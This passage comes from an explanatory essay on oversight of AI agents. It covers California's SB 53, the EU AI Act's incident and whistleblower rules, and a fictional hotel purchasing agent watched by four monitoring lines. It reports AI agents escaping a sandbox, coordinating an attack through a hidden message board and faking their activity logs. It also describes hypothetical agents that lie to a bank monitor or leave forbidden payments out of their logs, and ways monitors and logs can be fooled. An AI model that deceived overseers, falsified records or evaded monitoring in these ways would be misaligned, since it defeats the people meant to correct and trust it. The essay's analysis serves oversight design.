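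The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to three OpenAI bodies: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They reached the public only by posting the letter themselves, after their dismissal.

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, together with six reports from the previous six months. Outsiders could not otherwise have learned what these reports contain. But because OpenAI investigates the cases itself and chooses whether to publish them, readers cannot tell whether there were other serious cases, or how many.

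METR came closest to a separate reporting line, because it was outside OpenAI and could publish findings about it. But OpenAI chose METR, decided what it could examine and employed its technical contact. Any legal protection for staff who report dangers to the authorities would not by itself preserve an evaluator's access when its contact leaves.

OpenAI could make that access less dependent on one employee by regularly sending METR copies of the monitoring alerts and the record of halted jobs. The copies would come directly from the systems that produce them, with sensitive details removed under a published rule. METR would then notice if a report did not arrive, and could check OpenAI's summaries against records that OpenAI's managers had not selected. OpenAI would keep control of Control Room, since METR can report a failure to halt a job without having the power to halt it.

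## Laws on incident reports and whistleblowers in California and the European Union

OpenAI could decide what METR examined because no law required it to give an evaluator access. Under a legal duty to report, a company no longer chooses whether to tell the authorities about an incident the law covers, though in most cases it still writes the report. California's reporting law applies to developers of the most capable models, while the European Union's also applies to businesses that use AI.

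### What developers must tell California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have further duties. A bank or shop that only uses another company's model has no duties under SB 53.

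A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
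- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

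The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to attach logs. According to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can file reports through the same confidential portal. The office must review reports from developers but can ignore those from the public, so a victim's report is less likely to be read than a developer's.

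Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can therefore write an undemanding framework, but it must then follow it.

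Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its published promises. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second allegation, which the group made in September, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Anyone could notice that these assessments were missing because they were meant to be public, whereas only the state can notice when a confidential document is missing.

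The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company in that class. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

### Which employees the law protects

An employee can tell the authorities what a company leaves out of its incident reports. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who is eligible for protection.

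A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a covered job who has authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers dangerous activities even if they are legal. An engineer outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law concerns violations, so she has weaker protection if the company has broken no rule.

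The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so the provision would not protect conversations with METR like those at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

If a company punishes a covered employee, she has to show only that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is hard to prove for an employer that finds an unrelated fault in an employee soon after she reports a danger. A judge can also issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff from speaking up.

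Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The person who reports a concern receives monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the disclosure accuses. Directors thus learn of concerns that managers might prefer to keep from them, but a warning could be three months old by then, and the company is still investigating itself.

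### A company's own report and an inspection

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first prominent test of these rules, and it did not trigger them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no reported deaths or injuries and no reported loss near $1 billion. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation.

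KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a further reason that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. It is therefore reasonable to argue that the incident fell under the fourth heading, provided that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it did, because it may be the only one who knows there is anything to report.

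If OpenAI had been obliged to report, it would have written a short statement based largely on its own logs. Even an honest company can repeat its agents' falsehoods if it relies on logs they have altered. Hugging Face had better evidence, and had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. The delay would also have postponed the deadline. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a developer with poor monitoring more time to report.

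The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, went much deeper than such a statement would have. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An inspector with legal powers could have asked for the records from May and compared OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's, much as the colleges in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' readings.

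SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but usually needs some reason to suspect a violation first. For now, the state therefore trusts what companies say much more than it verifies it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while officials verify what they say, and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

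That may change in 2027. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). The state will also keep a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation.

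The order also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to house these verifiers in their laboratories, have their safety documents independently checked, and report a range of loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. One would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These are proposals, and new duties of this kind would need legislation. A verifier inside the laboratory would see much more than the Office of Emergency Services does, but would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors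 if the developer chose and paid the verifier.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The main monitoring duties of both concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

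Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. SB 53 has no similar rule to preserve evidence for inspectors.

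Companies do not have to do most of this yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. In practice, this also delays the duty to report incidents, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed.

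Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, which helps where a developer's own logs are incomplete or false.

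The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and they may report directly to an authority. In some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects those who go to the press. This group is wider than California's covered employees, but the directive only protects people who report a breach of the rules, while covered employees in California can also report a catastrophic danger that doesn't involve one.

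| Duty | Who writes the report | On whose evidence | Can the authority inspect for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | The developer | Mainly the developer's | SB 53 gives no such power |
| SB 53 summary of internal risk | The developer | The developer's | SB 53 gives no such power |
| SB 53 employee disclosure | The employee | What she learned at work | The attorney general can investigate |
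| AI Act notice from a deployer (from December 2027 at the earliest) | The deployer | The system's logs and the deployer's own records | Yes, including documents and, under strict conditions, source code |
| AI Act incident report from a provider (from December 2027 at the earliest) | The provider | The provider's investigation and the deployer's notice | Yes, as above |
| AI Act incident report on a general-purpose model | The model's provider | The provider's, plus outside sources under the code | Yes, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |

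### Unauthorised transfers at a bank

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI agent that pays their bills and runs on a large frontier developer's model. Over one weekend, the agent transfers $3 million from 400 accounts without permission and reports to the bank's monitoring program that the customers had approved the transfers.

In California, the bank has no duty under SB 53 because it did not train the model. The developer does not have to report the incident either. The transfers might have counted as theft if a person had made them, but $3 million is 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold, and nobody was injured. The agent deceived the bank's monitor, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer.

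If the agent had taken more than $1 billion, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. But the best evidence would be in the bank's ledger, which SB 53 does not require the bank to share. Even if the loss were only $3 million, a safety employee at the developer could go to the attorney general if they believed the same fault could cause a catastrophe. SB 53 would not protect a bank employee who did the same, because it binds only frontier developers.

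The EU AI Act does not list paying bills as a high-risk use, so Article 26 would not require the bank to monitor the agent, keep its logs or report the transfers, even after December 2027. If the agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness, the system would be high-risk from that date. The bank would then have to keep the logs and, if the loss amounted to serious harm to property, notify the provider, which would have to report it.

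The model's developer might already have to report the incident to the AI Office if the model is among the most capable and contributed to serious harm to property. The Act does not define how large a loss must be to count as serious, so a developer could argue that $3 million spread over 400 accounts does not qualify.

European banking law fills part of the gap. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must notify its financial supervisor of a major computer incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and the supervisor can inspect the bank. Here too the bank writes the first report, but its customers can read their own statements, which the agent does not write, and the bank would find it hard to leave 400 complaints out of its report.

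### Published figures

California has published no official count of incidents or whistleblower reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised totals, and the individual reports behind them are exempt from the state's public records law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cannot produce figures until they apply.

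Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first totals of reported incidents may not settle this. A total of zero could mean that a developer failed to report an incident, or that every developer obeyed the law and had nothing to report, since even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold.

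## A purchasing agent with four separate reporting lines

Reporting laws do little for a company that only uses an AI agent, so the company has to design most of the monitoring itself. In this fictional example, a hotel group lets an agent order linen, food and spare parts and pay the suppliers. The agent makes 1,000 payments a day, averaging $1,500, and may pay up to $5,000 at a time.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government cybersecurity agencies, describes how such an agent could go wrong. In its scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The activity triggers no alerts, and the logs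 look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend their access in stages. A thousand payments a day of up to $5,000 each is hard to reconcile with that advice. The hotel group should start with a few established suppliers and a limit of perhaps $200 per payment, and raise the limit only if the monitors work.

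### Four monitors and their superiors

The purchasing department runs the agent and gains when orders go through quickly, so it appoints none of the monitors. The agent does not have the bank password. It sends each payment instruction to a gateway, a fixed program on separate computers, which checks the instruction and either pays or refuses. A review desk that answers to the chief executive reads the daily alerts.

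| Line | Evidence source | Who appoints and pays the monitor | Who reads the reports | What the monitor can stop | How the line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions (secretary) | Every instruction that reaches the gateway | Legal department | Review desk, finance and auditors | Nothing directly, but the gateway refuses to pay if it cannot save an entry | The agent finds a way to pay that bypasses the gateway |
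| Reconciliation (treasurer) | Bank statements, delivery receipts and orders | Finance director | Review desk | Further payments to a supplier whose records do not match | The money has gone before the mismatch appears, or someone signs for goods that never came |
| Permissions and power to halt (garrison commander) | Signed permissions, spending totals and the rate of payment | Head of security | Review desk, and the chief executive after a halt | One payment, one supplier or every copy of the agent | A bad payment stays within the limits |
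| Unannounced audit (inspector) | All of the above, plus suppliers, warehouses and staff | The board's audit committee | The audit committee | Nothing directly, but the committee can order security to halt the agent | The auditors see few payments, and see them late |

The audit committee draws its auditors at random from several qualified firms, as the reformed system in Gujarat did. The committee and its auditors are the only readers listed in the table who do not answer to the chief executive, which matters if the chief executive wants the agent to keep running.

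### Two writers for one record

A harness is the software that runs an AI model, calls its tools and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. The best three keep a log that the harness can only add to.

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an old entry breaks the chain, but the chain can't show whether the entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check all 28 times because the harness had calculated the codes from the false records.

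Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness and had a program compare the two. In a test whose rules they had set beforehand, the program caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones. A missing entry is hard to spot even for a careful reader, and in a separate test, people who had only the harness's record recognised 37% of the altered copies.

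In the hotel group, the gateway writes the second record. Every hour, a program compares it with the agent's own log. A payment that appears only in the gateway's record was left out of the log, and a payment that appears only in the log never went through the gateway. Dai and colleagues tested coding agents, but payments should be easier to match because each has an account, an amount and a reference number.

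Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a company needs such independent evidence. An agent might make 20,000 permitted payments in a month and log them all. It might instead make the same payments plus a forbidden one, which it leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether the forbidden payment was made. Signing the log does not help, because a signature covers only the entries in it.

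The gateway cannot record a payment that bypasses it, but the bank statement will show the payment if it came from the company's account. The legal department could also tamper with the gateway's record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people must still trust any operator that keeps its own log. The legal department should therefore send the latest code in the hash chain to the outside auditors every day. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, explains that only such an outside copy can expose someone who rewrites the entire chain.

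### Permission for a particular payment

If a hotel manager approved a purchase by clicking "yes" in the agent's chat window, the agent's own software would write the record of the approval. Zhao discusses a similar case, in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms it in the chat. The firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, but the server has none. The confirmation proves only that the software recorded a click under the user's name.

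Managers in the hotel group sign permissions on such a server. Each permission lists the suppliers, their bank accounts, the limits on each payment and on the total, and the expiry date. One manager's permission for cleaning supplies covers three suppliers, up to $5,000 per payment and $20,000 for the month, so she does not have to approve each purchase. The gateway checks each payment against the permission and applies the two-record rule to the account number.

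If the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery, it creates a delegation chain, in which the manager's authority passes through one agent to another. The second agent should receive a narrower permission, such as $300 for one shipment until Friday, and that $300 should count towards the manager's total. Otherwise the purchasing agent could turn one allowance of $20,000 into five by passing it to five helpers. The six agencies recommend recording every grant in such a chain and giving each an expiry time.

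*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that each agent in a chain monitor the one it hired and send a signed report upwards. The hotel group would then learn about the freight agent from its own purchasing agent. A signature would establish who wrote the report but not whether it was true, so finance would still need a receipt from the freight company. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations that deal with other people's agents to send a receipt to the person behind the agent. If the hotel group's suppliers sent theirs straight to finance, finance would have another record that the purchasing agent did not write.

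Some of these parts are ordinary products and others are still proposals. Companies already use OAuth, a standard for issuing limited permissions to software, and in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST listed it among the standards that might suit agents. But *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) still asked the public how to keep tamper-proof logs, handle delegation and tie an agent's action to a person's approval. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. NIST's first project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the freight company's agent might not be covered.

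The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a more detailed draft. Under it, a click in the agent's interface does not by itself count as authorisation. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum log entry includes the requested action, such as a payment, but not details such as the recipient. The hotel group therefore has to add the payee, account and amount itself.

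### A supplier that never delivers

A criminal sets up a company that sells cleaning supplies, delivers two small orders and gets onto the approved list. The manager includes the company in the permission she gives the agent. On Monday the company emails the agent an offer of cheap detergent for $4,800, paid in advance, with delivery in a week. The agent accepts.

The supplier, the account and the amount all fit the permission, so the gateway pays. The gateway's record matches the agent's log, so the hourly comparison raises no alert. The bank statement also matches, and finance does not expect the goods until the following Monday. Similar offers arrive on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the agent accepts them all.

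On Friday the agent tries to pay for a fifth delivery. That would bring the month's total to $24,000, so the gateway refuses the payment and alerts the review desk. To the reviewer, it looks as if the hotel has used up its cleaning budget. The obvious response is to ask the manager for a higher limit, which would let the fraud continue. On Monday the first delivery fails to arrive, and finance reports a $4,800 payment for goods the warehouse has no record of receiving. The reviewer now has two alerts about the same supplier and asks security to block that supplier. The block applies to every copy of the agent, while purchases from other suppliers continue.

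The criminal has received $19,200, nearly four times the limit for one payment. The monthly limit determined the loss, but lowering it would also have restricted honest purchases. A better rule would cap the value of goods that each supplier has been paid for but has not delivered. With that cap at $5,000, the gateway would have refused the second payment and the loss would have been $4,800.

Two months later, auditors arrive without warning. They visit the supplier's address, find an empty shop, and learn that the purchasing department never checked the address. They also find that another approved supplier uses the same telephone number. Finance had not questioned that supplier because a warehouse employee had signed for every delivery. The auditors ask to see the goods, and nobody can find them.

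### A spare part that the gateway refuses

A compressor fails in a hotel's cold store. The agent finds a replacement for $2,300 from a supplier that the hotel has used for years and that ships only after payment. The supplier changed banks the week before. Finance confirmed the new account by telephone and updated its vendor record, but the manager's permission still lists the old account. At 9.10 the gateway refuses the payment because of this mismatch, even though the payment is correct.

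The gateway's record contains the refusal and the reason for it. Reconciliation cannot help because no money has moved and nothing has arrived. The reviewer finds the note about the telephone call and contacts the manager, who signs a new permission. The payment goes out at 10.00, and the hotel loses less than an hour.

If the review desk is a week behind, repairs to the cold store will be delayed and the hotel will lose the food inside. Staff will then want an exemption for urgent repairs, and the next criminal will use it by labeling a fraudulent invoice as one. Security should refuse the exemption and offer staff a faster way to reach a reviewer.

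The auditors look at refused payments as well as completed ones. They find that many of the false alarms occur when suppliers change bank accounts, and suggest that the manager sign a new permission each time a change is confirmed. The system should not update the permission automatically, because then anyone who could edit a supplier's record could redirect every payment to that supplier.

### Reading 59 alerts a day

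Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 daily payments are bad and that the first three lines together catch 4 of them. The table adds invented false-alarm rates for the 995 correct payments and assumes that no two lines flag the same correct payment.

| Line | Share of correct payments it objects to | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | 0.5% | 5 |
| Reconciliation | 3% | 30 |
| Permissions | 2% | 20 |
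| Total | 5.5% | 55 |

The desk receives 59 alerts a day, of which 55 are false. If each takes ten minutes to review, a reviewer working seven hours a day gets through 42 and leaves 17 unread. After 20 working days the backlog is 340 alerts, and a new one waits about eight working days.

The consequences depend on what the company does with unread alerts. If it holds the refused payments, suppliers wait more than a week for their money and staff look for ways around the gateway. If it releases them and ignores the other alerts, about 29% of the real alerts, or slightly more than one a day, go unread. At an invented loss of $3,000 each, the company loses almost $3,500 a day, far more than the $400 a day a second reviewer would cost.

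That conclusion depends on how common bad payments are. With only one every two days, a single reviewer would still have nearly as many false alarms to read, but unread alerts would cost only about $290 a day. A second reviewer would then cost more than she saved. The company would do better to reduce the false alarms. For example, if finance waited for part deliveries to be completed before objecting, its false-alarm rate might fall from 3% to 1%. The desk would then receive 39 alerts, few enough for one reviewer, though finance would notice some frauds later.

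Even a reviewer who keeps up with the alerts may stop paying attention when nearly 14 are false for every real one. Tomašev and colleagues say that organisations need to establish how many agents a person can supervise without too much fatigue or error. The auditors can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting harmless fake payments, much as Bagaeus tested the guards at Sardis with harmless letters. If they plant 20 payments that the desk ought to stop and it releases 8, the reviewers are no longer reading the alerts carefully.

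People could not replace the automatic checks. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the share of an agent's work that a monitor must check:

share to check = (target accuracy − agent's accuracy) / (agent's error rate × share of errors caught)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the target accuracy is 80% and the monitor catches 65% of the errors it checks for, so the monitor must check 85% of the work. The hotel's agent is right 99.5% of the time. To reach 99.9% with monitors that catch 80% of errors, the company has to check every payment (0.4 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 1). At ten minutes per payment, that would take 24 reviewers.

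Azevedo also warns of "masking", in which corrections make an agent look more reliable than it is. After corrections, 99.9% of the hotel group's payments are right, but the agent alone gets only 99.5% right. When the purchasing department asks for a higher spending limit, the board should look at the lower figure. Otherwise it would be treating the results of good monitoring as evidence that the agent needs less monitoring.

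The auditors add little to the number of bad payments caught each day. The other lines miss one bad payment a day, or 63 of the 63,000 payments in a quarter. A random sample of 200 payments has about an 18% chance of including one of these, and the auditors would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance. They should therefore spend most of their time testing the other three lines and following up on suspicious suppliers, and use a smaller random sample to look for problems nobody suspected.

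### Delay, privacy and the monitors' own access

The gateway approves or rejects a payment in a fraction of a second, but finance may have to wait a day for the bank statement and a week for the delivery. If an agent went wrong and sent a $5,000 payment every second, it would spend $18 million in the hour a security officer might need to stop it. The gateway should therefore pause all payments automatically once they exceed, say, $200,000 in an hour, which would stop this agent within 40 seconds. Because the agent normally spends about $150,000 an hour over a ten-hour day, this limit would also cause some false alarms on busy days.

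The records contain employees' names, sole traders' bank details, and sometimes medical purchases for a guest. Zhao recommends that the company keep only the fields the check needs in the second record and limit access to them. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the details and makes them unreadable after a set period. An auditor can still verify the hash chain to confirm that a decision took place, but cannot check whether the decision was right without the details. The company should therefore keep the details readable at least until the next audit.

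Each monitor also gains access that a thief could use:

- The legal department holds a list of every account and approval, so its staff need to read the record but not to make payments.
- Finance needs a bank login that can only read statements. With one that could also pay, an employee could steal money and then reconcile the theft.
- Security can bring the hotels' purchasing to a stop. It should be able to cancel a permission but not create one, or it could authorise its own payments.
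- Auditors can see everything, which makes their login the most valuable to steal. It should be read-only and expire when the visit ends, and the system should record what they open.

An AI model that helps the auditors adds another risk because it reads invoices from strangers. An instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the model to send the hotel group's records to a criminal, so the auditors should run it without email or internet access.

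### How an agent differs from a satrap

Darius had to remove only one satrap, Oroetes, but the hotel group may run 20 copies of its agent. Stopping one leaves 19 running, so security cancels permissions at the gateway, and the spending caps apply to all the copies together. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. But copying also lets the company test one copy on a thousand invoices, some of them forged, before it trusts the agent with money, which no king could do with a satrap.

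The two also differ in speed. Xenophon's inspector came once a year and could still find idle fields and correct the problem. By the time the hotel's auditors visit each quarter, the agent has made 63,000 payments, and much of the money may be unrecoverable. Inspection is too slow to contain a fault, so a fixed program has to do much of the garrison commander's job.

A satrap had relatives, farms and a fortune to lose, and the king could reward him with more. An agent has no family or estate, so the prospect of an audit does not deter it as it might deter a satrap or a factory owner in Gujarat. An audit changes the agent's behaviour only if someone uses the findings to retrain, restrict or replace it. The people who run and sell the agent have careers and contracts at stake, so audits can still deter them. A criminal also does not need to find a bribe the agent would value. A persuasive email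 may be enough, and sending it to every company that uses the same model costs almost nothing.

Surprise remains useful because, as the six agencies warn, agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A satrap could hear that an inspector was coming, but auditors can examine copies of past payments without alerting the agent.

The hotel group can record every instruction its agent sends through the gateway, whereas no Persian secretary could write down everything a satrap said and did. This is probably the group's greatest advantage over the king. But a complete record of actions does not show why the agent took them, and Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it. The agencies also point out that logs can become so long and repetitive that useful signs are hard to extract.

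Finally, the same company may supply both the agent and its monitors. The satrapy had no equivalent, although a secretary might depend on the satrap in other ways. If one developer's model runs the purchasing agent, reads the delivery notes and helps the auditors, all three may share its errors, and one faulty update can affect them all on the same day. The table of four lines would not show this, so the audit committee should ask for a second table listing the companies that supply the model, software and computers for each line.
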